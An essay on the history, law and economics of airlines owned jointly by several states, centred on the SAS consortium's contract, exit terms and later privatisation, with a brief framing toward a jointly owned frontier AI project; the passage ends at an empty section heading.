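# Why airlines owned by several states broke up or lasted, and what this suggests for a joint AI project

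## How and why states come to own an airline together

A joint airline is an airline in which two or more states hold shares, directly or through national companies. Governments have founded such airlines since the 1940s. Denmark, Norway and Sweden shared the Scandinavian Airlines System (SAS), and Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania shared East African Airways. Eleven French-speaking African states founded Air Afrique in 1961. Bahrain, Qatar, Oman and the emirate of Abu Dhabi owned Gulf Air together, and Malaysia and Singapore ran a single carrier for a few years. Most of these ventures collapsed, split or lost owners, but SAS flew for about half a century under a contract between three national companies.

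Companies in most industries can reach a bigger market by buying or merging with a foreign rival. Airlines seldom can, for legal reasons that largely explain why joint airlines have such unusual constitutions.

### Route rights and the nationality rule

The main treaty on civil aviation is the Chicago Convention, which states signed in December 1944 and which came into force in April 1947. It deals mostly with safety and security and leaves commercial matters to governments. Before an airline can run a scheduled service between two countries, those countries need an air services agreement, a treaty that specifies which airlines may fly between them and on what terms. Buissing (2026), in *Sustainable governance of aviation*, puts the number of these agreements at over 3,000, most of them between two states.

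Under these agreements, states exchange rights that aviation lawyers call freedoms of the air. *Open Skies for Africa* (Schlumberger 2010) defines them, and three matter here. The third freedom lets an airline carry passengers from its home country to a foreign one, and the fourth lets it carry passengers from there back to its home country. The fifth lets it carry passengers between that foreign country and a further one. The typical agreement of the 1960s also fixed capacity in advance, so route rights were scarce and valuable. They belonged to the state, which let an airline use them by naming ("designating") that airline to the other government.

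The other government does not have to accept the airline that a state names. Most agreements contain a nationality rule, which requires the state that names the airline, or that state's nationals, to substantially own and effectively control it. The rule stops airlines of third countries from using rights that their own governments gave nothing in exchange for. Ownership can be checked by counting shares. The United States, as Buissing notes, caps foreign holdings at 25% of an airline's voting stock, and the European Union requires that EU nationals own the majority. Control is harder to establish, because someone has to judge who really decides on budgets and business plans.

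If an airline in country A buys the airline of country B, which flies to forty other countries under B's agreements, each of those forty governments may object that B's airline is now really A's and refuse to let it fly there. A's own agreements help little, since they cover flights from A. The buyer has paid for aircraft and crews but may lose the routes.

The United States at first refused to let Virgin Nigeria fly to New York because it looked like a British airline, although Nigerian institutions held 51% of it and Virgin Atlantic only 49%, according to *Regional Liberalization Arrangements in West/Central Africa* (2007) by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that the Chicago Convention set up. Russia threatened to ban Austrian Airlines after the German group Lufthansa took it over. When Air France and KLM merged, they took great care to preserve each airline's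 original nationality, Buissing observes.

A government that wants to allow foreign ownership of its airlines cannot remove the obstacles alone. The World Economic Forum pointed out in 2016 that the rule has two layers, national laws that cap foreign ownership and clauses in agreements with other states, so repealing the first leaves the second in place. Colombia told ICAO in a conference paper that after opening its airlines to foreign capital, it had to ask Canada, the United States and the European Union for waivers. *Frustrating questions of ownership and control*, from the trade newsletter Aviation Strategy, attributes the survival of ownership limits to national pride, defence, the protection of jobs and, probably above all, inertia. ICAO's *Compilation of information on air carriers ownership* (2025) still finds nationality clauses in many agreements.

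### How a shared airline satisfies the rule

At the Chicago conference, Australia and New Zealand proposed a world authority that would own the aircraft on the main international routes and fly them on behalf of all states. Brazil moved an amendment against the plan, the United States supported Brazil, and the conference dropped it. Goreish's 1970 McGill University thesis, *The Problem of Registration and Nationality of Aircraft*, treats Articles 77 to 79 of the Chicago Convention as what remained of the plan.

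Articles 77 to 79 of the Chicago Convention allow states to run airlines together, according to the treaty text kept by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1953). Under Article 77, nothing in the convention prevents two or more states from forming joint operating organisations or pooling their services, provided they observe the rest of the convention. Article 78 lets ICAO's Council suggest such ventures. Article 79 lets a state take part either through its government or through an airline company, which may be public, private or mixed. None of these articles obliges other countries to let the joint airline in. The nationality rule is in the separate agreements between states, so the owners of a joint airline have to deal with it there.

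States have come to own airlines together in two ways. In SAS, each of the three countries kept its own company, and each company kept its country's route rights. When one of the companies negotiates with a foreign government, it acts as both a member of the joint business and its agent. The agreement records this in what lawyers call the "SAS clause". The governments held half of each company. According to Aviation Strategy's *SAS* (2002), this secured the national ownership that the agreements required.

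The alternative is for all the owners to treat one carrier as their own. The founders of Air Afrique wrote into the Treaty of Yaoundé, their founding agreement, that the company had the nationality of every member state. A treaty among the owners cannot bind other states, so foreign partners still had to consent. Mali did so in 1964, in letters accepting Air Afrique as the carrier of Niger. In the same year, France similarly waived the ownership test for Kenya's designated airline for as long as the countries of East Africa effectively controlled it.

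Sharing an airline could even improve a country's bargaining position. Goreish reports that foreign governments gave concessions to SAS more readily than they might have to any one of its members, since they would not have to negotiate with the other two later. Some also treated Scandinavia as a single territory, and SAS obtained fifth-freedom rights that might otherwise have been impossible to get.

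Under either arrangement, the individual states were still the parties to the air services agreements, so a government that left could take its rights with it and name a new airline. This matters in every case that follows because it improves an owner's outside option, meaning what it could do instead of staying in the venture and what it would lose by leaving. Air Afrique's members tried to prevent this by giving the company an exclusive concession on their international traffic rights, with exceptions for domestic services and flights to neighbours, but the concession applied to a state only while it remained a member.

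Registering the aircraft was a smaller difficulty. Under the convention an aircraft has the nationality of the one state that registers it, and Article 77 left ICAO's Council to decide how this should apply to aircraft of international agencies. The Council did not accept non-national registration until 1967. In the meantime the airlines used national registers. SAS divided its fleet among three of them in the ratio 3:2:2, East African Airways divided its fleet equally among three, and Air Afrique registered all its aircraft in the Ivory Coast.

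### Why share an airline at all

States with small home markets have an economic reason to share an airline. Many of the things a long-distance airline needs, such as jets, a maintenance base, a stock of spare parts and sales offices abroad, cannot be bought in small amounts. A carrier with a small home market has too few passengers to spread the cost over, and if it flies a distant route only once or twice a week, business travellers will choose another airline. Two or three small markets together may fill a more frequent service. According to *SAS*, the simple reason for the Scandinavian venture was that none of the national companies was large enough to sustain adequate international services alone.

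Newly independent states were also short of money and trained people. The Congolese representative on ICAO's Council explained in 1965 that Air Afrique and its East and Central African counterparts had grown out of the need for viable airlines in countries with little money, many of which had no means of communication other than flying. Equipment also became outdated quickly. East African Airways bought Comet jets in 1960 and replaced them in 1966 and 1967.

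Yet poverty and small markets alone do not lead states to form a joint airline. Schlumberger writes that most newly independent African states founded their own carriers, and many of these failed. The carriers typically used profits from routes to the former colonial power to pay for costly domestic networks. This model was also a constant temptation for members of a joint airline, since a government with one lucrative route to Paris or London could reasonably wonder why it should share the proceeds.

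### Three legal forms

States that share an airline have used three kinds of legal vehicle. Air Afrique was a treaty company, which the member governments created by signing a treaty with the company's articles of incorporation attached. They subscribed for the shares alongside a French partner. The treaty and the articles governed the company. Where they didn't cover a matter, principles common to the members' national laws applied, provided they were compatible with both documents.

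East African Airways began as a statutory corporation, a public body created by legislation, and served several territories. A British Order in Council established it in 1945, when a single imperial government could legislate for all of them. Goreish records that the territories supplied its capital as loans and guarantees and contributed no equity, so it is a little loose to speak of their "shares" in those early years. In 1967, after independence, the three states re-founded the airline under the treaty that created the East African Community, which had its own ministers and legislative assembly. Each state appointed two of the airline's ten directors, and the Community's highest body, made up of the three heads of state, appointed the other four. Other Community institutions licensed the routes, supervised safety and settled labour disputes. An airline set up this way has the support of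 a complete public administration, but it is also exposed to anything that disrupts that administration.

SAS was a consortium, a venture run as one business under a contract between companies that remain legally separate. No government charter gave it legal personality. The three parent companies were liable without limit for its debts, kept their real estate in Scandinavia and leased it to SAS, and agreed not to run or support a rival. Lawyers disagreed for years over how to classify SAS, and one Scandinavian judge, Bahr, settled on *sui generis*, in a class of its own.

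### What the owners quarrel over

The founding documents are good evidence of what governments expected to fight about, but not of how those fights would turn out. Much of the trouble starts with the hub, the airport where an airline concentrates its connections, maintenance and staff. An efficient small airline has one hub, or at most a few, so some owners must go without. The East African treaty put the headquarters in Nairobi, Kenya, and directed future development as far as possible to Uganda and Tanzania, with priority for Uganda. Air Afrique's articles gave it a head office in the capital of every member state, but in practice it ran from Abidjan, in the Ivory Coast.

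An airline's jobs and spending tend to concentrate around its hub, so the owners wrote rules to spread them. SAS had to keep its personnel and aircraft in proportion to its parent companies' stakes, which were three sevenths Swedish and two sevenths each Danish and Norwegian. East African Airways had to distribute its purchases, and its contributions to foreign-exchange reserves, equitably among the partner states. Such rules reduce conflict among the owners but make the airline somewhat less efficient, because work such as engine repair can't always be done where it is cheapest.

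Owners also dispute routes. A government may want flights to a remote district that will never be profitable, and the other owners will question why they should share the loss. The East African rules entitled the airline to compensation from a state that demanded such a service, while in Scandinavia the parties had to agree on conditions case by case.

Prestige is harder to provide for in an agreement. Many states want a flag carrier, an airline they treat as their own on international routes, and may not be satisfied with one they share with their neighbours. Dividing the aircraft registrations among the owners, in whatever ratio, does not fully meet that wish.

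A capital call is a demand that the owners pay in more money, usually in proportion to their shares. It tends to come when the airline is losing money, and a recession may have left the owners' treasuries short as well. If one owner refuses, the rest must pay its part, accept a change in the shareholdings or let the airline shrink. Even at SAS, which needed fresh capital from the three states to expand in 1950, three parliaments had to consent. Capital calls also revive the earlier grievances, because a country that has neither the hub nor many of the jobs is still asked to pay the same amount per share.

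### Ways of breaking up, and two meanings of survival

A jointly owned airline can break up through withdrawal, division or liquidation. In a withdrawal, one owner leaves and the others carry on, as happened when Cameroon left Air Afrique in 1971 and Gabon left in 1977. In a division, the owners split the business between them, as Malaysia and Singapore did. In a liquidation, the airline closes and its assets are sold. Air Afrique went into liquidation in April 2002, decades after Cameroon and Gabon left, when efforts to agree on a rescue package backed by Air France had failed.

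An airline can survive after its joint state ownership ends, and people who cite these cases often confuse the two. SAS still flies, but the partnership between its three governments has ended. In 2001 the owners exchanged their holdings in the three parent companies for shares in a single Swedish company, and of the three governments only Denmark's remains a shareholder, with about 26%, according to the encyclopedia mirror Surf Wiki. Air Afrique lost Cameroon and Gabon, but the remaining states continued to own it jointly for another quarter of a century. When an airline is divided, the old firm disappears, though its aircraft and crews may be at work the next morning under new names. Passengers and employees will care mostly about the firm, but the survival of the partnership matters more to a government that joined in order to have a say in something it could not build alone.

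Some people now propose that several states jointly own a company that develops frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Like a jointly owned airline, such a company would need large and repeated investment, have to put its equipment and staff in some country's territory, and need terms for an owner who wants to leave. Governments have been trying to settle these matters with airlines for about eighty years, and the results are documented.

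## SAS: the contract that held three countries together

In the late 1930s the national airlines of Denmark, Norway and Sweden planned a joint service across the Atlantic, but Germany invaded Denmark and Norway before it could start. According to *The SAS Group*, a company history updated by Frederick C. Ingram, the three airlines kept negotiating in secret during the war. In 1943 investors in neutral Sweden ordered seven Douglas DC-4 airliners for the future partnership, and the Danes smuggled their share of the down payment to Sweden at great risk.

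### From two pools to one business

The partners merged their operations in stages, starting with the longest routes. On 31 July 1946 they agreed to fly to North and South America as a single business. This arrangement, which the Swedish government later described to parliament (Kungl. Maj:t, 1950), already had the main features of the final SAS. The Swedish, Danish and Norwegian sides put in aircraft and money in the ratio 3:2:2 and divided profits and losses in the same way. Each was liable to outsiders for all the venture's debts.

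In Europe they were more cautious. Under an agreement of January 1948, each company flew its own part of a common timetable and paid most of its own costs. They pooled the revenue and divided it according to how much traffic each had carried, measured in tonne-kilometres (weight times distance). A company therefore kept what it saved by cutting its own costs, but had to share what it gained by attracting better-paying passengers. The three airlines and their two joint organisations each had a separate management, and settling accounts between the companies caused friction.

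All three companies did very badly in 1948, and 1949 looked little better. The directors asked three of their members to find out whether the companies could keep the partnership and run it more cheaply. In December 1949 the three recommended that SAS become one business under one board and one managing director. They expected this to save about 12.5 million Swedish kronor a year on combined costs of some 132 million, and thought that ending the partnership would be a misfortune for everyone.

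In January 1950 all three boards accepted the plan in principle, provided their governments approved. The Norwegian company, Det Norske Luftfartselskap (DNL), was the weakest of the three. By the end of 1949 it had built up a deficit of 34.4 million Norwegian kroner, more than its share capital of 25.25 million. To make it solvent, the shareholders had to write down their old shares by 80% and the Norwegian state had to write off 16 million kroner in loans. The Danish company, Det Danske Luftfartselskab (DDL), had lost about 27% of its share capital. DNL's condition also put the Danes and the Swedes at risk, because lenders could seek payment from them for anything it failed to pay.

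The reorganisation also changed who owned the parent companies. The companies' negotiators wanted the state and private investors to hold equal stakes in each one, which also suited the nationality rule. Sweden had already made this change in 1948. Until then, the state had owned 99% of Aktiebolaget Aerotransport (ABA) (Kungl. Maj:t, 1948), and private investors had owned a second company, SILA. SILA was Sweden's partner on the American routes and ABA on the European ones (Kungl. Maj:t, 1961). The two merged under ABA's name, and each group of owners took half the shares. In 1950 the Norwegian state agreed to raise its stake in DNL from just under 20% to half, and the Danish government was ready to accept the same principle for DDL, of which it owned less than 18%.

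The partners also had to even out the fleet, since ABA owned more than its share. DDL paid ABA about 8.2 million Swedish kronor for aircraft and spare parts, and DNL paid about 12.7 million. Each also bought a new DC-6 in the United States. This left ABA with six DC-6s and the others with four each, a ratio of 3:2:2. The three directors had suggested in 1949 that the companies keep their own aircraft and lease them to SAS, but the negotiators preferred that SAS own them, to spread the risk more evenly.

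The companies signed the new agreement on 8 February 1951 and applied it retroactively from 1 October 1950, according to the Swedish government's history of the partnership (Regeringen). Sweden formally approved it on 25 February (Kungl. Maj:t, 1969).

Each government also promised to cover its own company's losses for five years, up to a total of 11 million Swedish kronor, 10 million Danish kroner and 10 million Norwegian kroner respectively. The officials who designed this guarantee insisted it was neither a loan nor a subsidy. A company had to repay only out of later surpluses, it paid a fee of 1% a year on what it owed, and its government could forgive whatever was left in 1975. The Swedish agency Statskontoret regarded the scheme as state support and objected that the rate should not be below the treasury's own borrowing rate. *The SAS Group* describes SAS as unsubsidised from its inception,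 which slightly overstates the case. The guarantee also continued beyond the difficult first years for which the governments had intended it. Kungl. Maj:t (1970) proposed five more years although results had improved, and Utrikesdepartementet's *Överenskommelse med Danmark och Norge om ekonomisk garanti till vissa flygbolag* (1983) contains another renewal, for a larger sum, from October 1982.

### Shares, votes and the business principle

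SAS's *Consortium Agreement* (1951) has seventeen sections. Its current text lists nine amendment dates between 1956 and 2012 and includes a further change from 2019, so some of the wording was written long after the signing. Comparing it with the draft that the Swedish government printed in 1950 shows which rules are original.

Ownership is divided 3:2:2, and under §2 the partners share property, profits and losses in the same proportions. But under §7 of the amended text each company has one vote at the parties' meeting, where a majority normally decides. The partners also had equal votes in 1951, when the boards of the three parent companies sat together as the board of SAS and each could cast up to six votes.

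Equal voting took little power from Sweden, even though Sweden held the largest share. If votes had followed shares, Sweden would have had three out of seven, too few to win alone, and any two partners would still have had a majority. As long as each country voted as a block, the same pairs would win under either rule. Sweden conceded more by accepting less than half of the shares, since the companies expected about half of their sales within Scandinavia to come from Sweden. SAS was hard to paralyse because no partner could block ordinary decisions alone, but this also meant that any two partners could outvote the third.

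The agreement also puts commercial aims ahead of balance between the three countries. Under §1, "sound business considerations, practice and policy" govern everything SAS does. Under §3, SAS must make every effort to divide its activities reasonably between the countries, but only within the limits of §1. A manager who can repair engines more cheaply in Copenhagen than in Oslo is therefore entitled to do so, and can point to the contract if a Norwegian minister complains. The limits of §1 also apply to the balance of Danes, Norwegians and Swedes among senior officials at head office, representatives abroad and flight crews. The 1950 draft put even more weight on merit, because it allowed national balancing only between equally qualified people.

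In 1950 the agreement included an exception that let each parent company, if its government asked, demand that SAS fly unprofitable domestic routes on terms to be agreed. The amended agreement has no such clause.

Under §5, the national aircraft registers do not give any partner an advantage. The partners divide the registrations of each aircraft type in roughly the same ratio, and legal title follows the register. Between themselves, though, they treat every aircraft as belonging to SAS, which can use, lease or sell it. If an aircraft registered in Norway loses money or crashes, the Norwegian company does not bear the loss alone.

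Under §2, the three companies are jointly and severally liable for SAS's debts, so a creditor can demand the full amount from any one of them. If SAS owes 7 billion kronor and cannot pay, the lenders can collect all of it from the Danish company, which can then recover 3 billion from the Swedish company and 2 billion from the Norwegian one. If the Norwegian company is insolvent, the other two must cover its 2 billion. This arrangement made SAS a safer borrower, but it also gave each partner a strong interest in the others' finances.

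The partners added a war clause in 1956, eleven years after the occupation of two of the three countries ended. If war or preparation for war prevents one company from taking part, the others may keep flying for the joint account of all three. The absent company keeps its ownership, and afterward the partners settle up as though the emergency had never happened.

### The promise not to compete

The original agreement also contained a non-compete clause. Under §1, no partner may directly or indirectly run, support or take an interest in the kind of business that SAS does unless the other partners agree.

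Suppose a route earns SAS 7 million kronor a year, of which the Norwegian company's share is 2 million. If that company could move the route to an airline of its own, it would keep all 7 million, gaining 5 million at its partners' expense. Each partner would therefore be tempted to take its best routes out of SAS and leave the poor ones in, while still drawing its share of whatever profit remained. The temptation is greatest for the partners with the smallest stakes, because they give up the smallest share of a route's profit when they remove it from SAS.

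The parent companies had also handed over the aircraft and staff they would have needed to compete, which probably mattered as much as the promise. In 1950 their negotiators and officials from the three governments discussed whether a parent company that could not agree on terms with SAS should be free to fly domestic routes itself. The officials thought it should not, and pointed out that it would have neither the aircraft nor the staff to do so.

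However, the clause binds the companies and not the governments, which can license other airlines. Norway had already done so. In February 1949 it gave the private Norwegian airline Braathens SAFE a five-year licence for a route to the Far East, where the Danish and Swedish companies also held a licence. Norway had first asked DNL for its opinion, and DNL consulted SAS and said it had no objection if the licence contained certain conditions. The officials left the licence unchanged in 1950 and recommended only that DNL be allowed to comment on any renewal. They wanted to concentrate scheduled international flying in SAS, but the governments kept the right to license others for routes that SAS could not or would not fly on acceptable terms. The governments also kept complete freedom over charter flights.

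So the contract protected the partners against one another, but they depended on policy for protection against rivals the governments might license. The clause also does not cover a partner that has already left, so such a company could start a competing airline at once, as long as it did not use the SAS name.

### Leaving, and what a leaver would receive

A partner can't simply resign from SAS. Section 14, which is almost unchanged since 1950, allows a departure in two situations.

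In the first situation, two partners can expel the third if it commits a more than minor breach of the agreement, or if its finances become so weak that the joint liability is a considerably greater burden on the other two than it was at the start. The expelled company leaves six months after they give notice. In the second, a partner chooses to leave because the other two have voted for an expansion that requires new money from the owners, or for a substantial cut in the business. It must give notice within one month of that vote, and it leaves six months after giving notice.

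In both cases the departing company receives its share of the consortium's net assets, but the valuation depends on why it leaves. Suppose a company owns two sevenths of SAS, an orderly sale of everything SAS owns would bring in 14 billion kronor after debts, and the latest approved accounts value the same net assets at 10.5 billion.

- If the company leaves because it will not fund an expansion, it receives two sevenths of the sale value, or 4 billion.
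- If its partners expel it for reasons beyond its control, such as intervention by its government or a financial crisis at home, it also receives 4 billion.
- If they expel it for any other reason, the book value acts as a ceiling, and it receives at most two sevenths of 10.5 billion, or 3 billion.

The ceiling does not apply to items whose value depends only on official quotations, such as listed securities. It also has no effect when the sale value is below the book value. If aircraft prices collapsed and a sale would bring in just 7 billion, the company would receive 2 billion whatever its reason for leaving.

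A departing partner's payout never includes goodwill, the extra value of a working business over its separate assets. If a buyer would pay 21 billion for SAS as a going concern, two sevenths of the airline would be worth 6 billion, and even a partner leaving on the best terms would give up 2 billion of that. The remaining partners would keep the name, and their shares would grow in proportion. If Norway left, Sweden would have three fifths and Denmark two fifths.

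A partner that fears growth fares much better under the formula than one that is tired of losses. Under §11 of the amended text, a majority of the partners can require all three to contribute money to cover a loss (in 1951 the board had this power). Such a capital call doesn't give any partner the right to leave. A partner that refuses to pay is in breach, and the others may expel it and pay it no more than book value, unless it can show that the cause was beyond its control. But if two partners vote for expensive new aircraft against the third's wishes, they may have to buy it out for 4 billion just when they need cash, so they have good reason to compromise.

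A partner that leaves must also help transfer the consortium's rights to the others. That duty probably could not cover route rights under air services agreements, which belong to the states. A departing country could therefore have given its routes to a new airline, but that airline would have started without the brand and the connecting network. But a partner expelled for reasons beyond its control may rejoin once those reasons have passed.

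Disputes over these terms go to arbitration under §16, never to an ordinary court. If the partners cannot agree on arbitrators, the heads of the Danish, Norwegian and Swedish supreme courts each appoint one, and the three arbitrators choose their own chairman, procedure and governing law. The agreement doesn't require a neutral outsider. The partners evidently trusted one another's senior judges, which might not be true of joint airline owners in many other places.

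All three companies were still in the consortium in 2000, so nobody had tested the exit formula. Its influence up to then can only have come from what the partners expected it to do.

### Workshops, posts and the crisis of 1961

The first serious conflict was over the business principle, which the partners qualified before they signed the agreement. On 28 October 1950 the three companies drew up a separate aide-mémoire, whose contents Kungl. Maj:t (1962) later reported to the Swedish parliament. They agreed that business principles must sometimes give way to national interests and to the Scandinavian character of SAS, and mentioned each state's defence preparedness in particular. They would try to divide workshop jobs between Denmark, Norway and Sweden in the ratio 2:2:3, and use the same ratio as a guide in hiring. The head office would be in Stockholm "for the time being".

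The 1950 staffing plans fit this document better than they fit the agreement. The planners hoped to cut the office staff in Scandinavia from about 3,400 to as few as 2,900. They expected no important change among the 1,900 workshop and hangar workers, of whom about 850 were in Sweden, 550 in Denmark and 500 in Norway. Those numbers were already close to the owners' shares, so almost all the savings would come from elsewhere.

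The SAS agreement itself provides only for a reasonable balance of nationalities among staff. The fixed ratio, which the trade newsletter Aviation Strategy says SAS had to maintain among its personnel, came from the side document and, for pilots, from labour contracts that obliged SAS to aim for 2:2:3 until February 1967.

This arrangement lasted while money was available. Around 1960 SAS made heavy losses, and by 1961 the owners considered their original capital used up. That July they put in another 210 million Swedish kronor, 90 million from the Swedish company and 60 million from each of the others. As a condition, the states required SAS to follow strictly commercial principles from then on, even if a country's part of the work became smaller than the founders had intended.

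The three transport ministers also appointed a committee of six, two from each country, chaired by the Norwegian lawyer Jens Hauge. In December 1961 the committee concluded that the agreement had ranked the owners' aims correctly and that the side document was out of date. It asked the companies to declare formally that the conflicting provisions no longer applied. It thought national prestige was no longer a good reason for choosing the site of a workshop or the head office, and that SAS should study whether it needed one technical base or several, as any other company would.

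The committee also found the board unwieldy. Since the boards of all three parent companies sat on it, SAS had 32 directors and ten deputies. In July 1962 a board of six took over, with two members proposed by each company. The old board became an assembly that met twice a year, supervised the new board and decided where the head office should be. People in Denmark and Norway had been arguing over whether directors answered to the shareholders who had appointed them. The committee objected to directors arriving with fixed instructions, and said that directors appointed by a state should not have to consult their ministry first.

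It still kept some national balance, recommending that the managing director and his deputies be of different Scandinavian nationalities as far as qualifications allowed, for instance one Dane, one Norwegian and one Swede. It also admitted that having owners in three countries made some division of the work unavoidable, and that other airlines didn't have this problem.

Politics decided this dispute twice. In 1950 the companies set aside their own ranking of aims to satisfy national interests, and in 1961 the governments restored it because they were being asked to pay. The contract still helped, because it gave everyone an agreed rule to return to, so the governments didn't have to negotiate a new one in the middle of a financial crisis.

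### Copenhagen's hub and Norway's place

The agreement does not name a hub. According to *The SAS Group*, SAS formally chose one in the 1980s under Jan Carlzon, who became chief executive in 1981 after the airline's first loss in eighteen years. SAS made Copenhagen its European hub and arranged its flights to connect there, while Oslo and Stockholm became secondary hubs that linked SAS with smaller domestic services. Aviation Strategy found the same ranking of the three airports in 2002.

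Sweden, the largest owner, therefore did not get the largest airport operation. A connecting network works best when flights meet in one place, so the business principle supported a single main hub, and Sweden had no veto it could use to insist on Stockholm. On this point the contract probably mattered more than politics. Sweden did have the head office, which the companies had placed just outside Stockholm as a temporary measure and which was still there in 1999, almost half a century later. The result resembles a bargain that gave Denmark the hub and Sweden the administration, although no clause of the agreement provides for one.

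Concentrating on Copenhagen weakened SAS in Sweden. In the 1990s the Finnish airline Finnair made Stockholm its second hub, close to the SAS head office.

Norway had grounds for complaint from the beginning, since it had neither the main hub nor the head office. It supplied two sevenths (29%) of the capital, but under the 1950 staffing plan it would have only 600 to 700 of the roughly 2,900 office jobs, or about 21% to 24%. Sweden would have about half once the 400 head-office jobs had moved to Stockholm. The planners could reply that Norway would bring in only about 23% of sales within Scandinavia. Both sides had a fair argument, because the agreement fixed each country's share of the capital but not its share of the customers or jobs.

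Norway nevertheless stayed. The agreement gave DNL as many votes on the board as its larger Swedish partner, and in 1962 SAS still divided its maintenance among Copenhagen, Oslo and Stockholm. The Norwegian state also remained free to license Braathens, and in the 1990s British Airways teamed up with Braathens on some routes. For Norwegians who disliked SAS, a domestic competitor was an easier remedy than leaving the consortium.

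SAS's seventeen profitable years before its loss in 1980 made all this easier to bear, because owners seldom quarrel over capital when nobody is asking them for more. The losses of the early 1990s led to job cuts, but the biggest upheaval of those years came from a failed merger, not from the owners' national interests. SAS spent most of 1993 trying to merge with KLM, Swissair and Austrian Airlines, and the talks broke down over the choice of an American partner. Carlzon left after this failure, and under his successor, Jan Stenberg, SAS removed some of the administrative duplication that had built up across the three countries.

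### Renewing the agreement

The 1951 agreement was to run for 25 years from October 1950. Section 17 (§18 in the original) required the partners to begin talks on continuing at least a year before it expired. If they failed to agree, they were to wind up SAS under a separate clause that gave each a share of every type of asset, in the ratio 3:2:2. An owner that wanted to leave could therefore wait until the term ended and avoid the penalties in §14.

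In December 1958, almost seventeen years before the agreement was due to expire, the partners extended it from 1975 to 1985. One reason was that SAS needed long-term loans, and lenders want to know that the companies liable for a debt will still be partners when it falls due. Renewing early also prevented any owner from using an approaching deadline to extract better terms from the others.

The companies could not renew the agreement entirely on their own, because their flying rights at home came from government licences. The officials had recommended in 1950 that these licences last as long as the agreement, so a long extension eventually had to go to politicians. In 1986 and 1987, the Danish government asked parliament to extend the SAS licence to 30 September 2005. Folketingstidende (1987), the record of the Danish parliament, contains an amendment from Dohrmann, a member of the Progress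 Party, to end it in 2000 instead. He complained, on behalf of charter airlines and travellers, that the large majority was once again favouring SAS with a monopoly. He did not claim that Sweden or Norway was getting too much out of the partnership.

Later versions of the agreement were due to end in 2020, and the 2019 change extended it to 2040. By 2019, the parties were no longer companies half owned by the three states. According to Aviation Strategy, the governments had discussed replacing the three parent companies' separate shares with a single share for more than two decades. In April 2001, the Swedish government asked parliament to approve the change (Regeringen, *Förändring av aktiestrukturen i SAS*, 2001).

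## SAS: how the states stopped being joint owners

In July 2001 shares in a new Swedish company, SAS AB, began trading in Stockholm, Copenhagen and Oslo. The company had taken over SAS's three parent companies, whose public and private owners received its shares in exchange. Sweden held 21.4%, and Denmark and Norway 14.3% each. These stakes matched the earlier division of ownership. Each state had owned half of its country's parent company, and the Swedish parent had held three sevenths of SAS and the Danish and Norwegian parents two sevenths each.

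The terms of leaving changed far more. Under the consortium agreement, a partner could withdraw only in narrow circumstances and received nothing for goodwill. A shareholder in a listed company can sell on any trading day without asking the other owners, at a price that includes whatever investors think the goodwill is worth. The shareholder also has no duty to help cover losses, as the consortium partners did. If it declines to buy new shares, its percentage stake shrinks.

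### Fewer reasons to share

By then the three countries had less need of a common airline. Since 1993 European law has allowed any airline owned and controlled by EU states or their nationals to fly between member states, and since 1997 it has also allowed these airlines to fly domestic routes in other member states. Norway, which is outside the EU, adopted the same rules. An airline therefore no longer needed Danish, Norwegian and Swedish parent companies to hold all three countries' route rights within Europe. The governments also could no longer protect SAS by refusing licences to its rivals. Nationality clauses still mattered on many routes to other continents, so the three countries still had some reason to keep the old structure.

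The other reason for joint ownership had been size. In 1997 SAS helped found Star Alliance, a group of airlines that sell seats on one another's flights. This gave it access to a worldwide network through contracts rather than shared ownership.

Low-cost airlines also weakened the case for public ownership. Ryanair and easyJet could fly Scandinavians to much of Europe without any investment from the three governments. Norwegian Air Shuttle, then a small company, flew regional routes for SAS's rival Braathens. It lost that work when SAS bought Braathens in 2001, became a low-cost carrier in 2002, and grew into a large airline. SAS struggled to match such competitors on price. In 2025, it still listed its "historically high-cost structure" among the main risks in its annual report.

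### The calls that all three governments answered

The financial crisis of 2008 led the new company to seek large amounts of capital from its owners for the first time. SAS raised about 6 billion Swedish kronor in 2009 and about 5 billion in 2010 through rights issues, in which existing shareholders may buy new shares in proportion to those they already own. All three governments bought their full portion. Sweden paid roughly 1.3 billion kronor in 2009 and 1.1 billion in 2010, and Denmark and Norway each paid about two thirds as much.

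In November 2012 SAS was close to bankruptcy and needed a credit line of 3.5 billion kronor. Seven banks provided half, and the three states and a foundation of Sweden's Wallenberg family, the largest private shareholder, provided the rest. The lenders required a savings plan, and the unions accepted lower pay and poorer pensions after talks that ran past their deadline.

The European Commission, which polices subsidies in the EU, investigated the credit line and concluded in 2014 that it contained no state aid, because a private investor in the governments' position would also have lent on those terms. Under this test, a European government that puts money into a joint airline has to be able to show that it expects a return. It may still invest out of national interest or solidarity with its neighbours, but it then needs the Commission's approval, which usually comes with conditions. In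 1951 the three governments had to satisfy only their own parliaments when they guaranteed their companies' losses.

### Norway sells

Norway sold its stake in SAS while the airline was making money. In October 2016, Norway and Sweden each sold about a fifth of their shares. In November 2017, SAS issued new shares to investors, which cut Norway's stake to 9.9% and Sweden's to 14.8%, while Denmark kept about 14%. Norway sold its remaining shares in June 2018. Its government had said for years that it saw no particular reason for the state to own part of an airline.

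The sale caused no dispute over aircraft, routes or jobs. SAS kept flying from Oslo, and the Norwegian treasury received the market price. Under the old agreement, Norway could not have left merely because it no longer wanted to be an owner.

Norway had the least to lose by selling its SAS shares, because it had neither the hub nor the head office, and it had another big airline, Norwegian Air Shuttle. But its government was also selling shares in other companies at the time, so the division of benefits within SAS may have had little to do with the decision.

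### The pandemic rescue

In the spring of 2020 the pandemic grounded most of the SAS fleet. Denmark and Sweden guaranteed most of a 3.3 billion kronor credit line for the airline. Norway guaranteed loans to SAS of up to 1.5 billion Norwegian kroner, but through a scheme for airlines serving Norway that also benefited Norwegian Air Shuttle and the regional carrier Widerøe. When SAS needed new capital, Norway declined to become an owner again.

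Denmark and Sweden went ahead without it. In August 2020 the Commission approved their plan to invest up to about 11 billion kronor. More than half was in hybrid bonds, a kind of debt that ranks behind ordinary loans and that accountants may treat as equity. SAS records that it issued 6 billion kronor of these bonds to the two governments in October 2020. Holders of 2.25 billion kronor of its ordinary bonds had to exchange them for a mix of hybrid bonds and shares. Afterwards each government owned 21.8% of the company, so they were now equal partners, as they had never been under the 3:2:2 formula. In 2021 they added another credit line of 3 billion kronor, half from each.

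Ryanair challenged the Commission's approval, and in May 2023 the EU's General Court annulled it because the terms gave SAS too little incentive to buy back the states' new shares. The Commission's own pandemic rules required such aid to cost the company more the longer a government kept its shares. The Commission approved the rescue again that November. European law allowed governments to rescue an airline by buying shares, but treated their ownership as an emergency measure that should end.

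### Sweden refuses, and SAS goes to court

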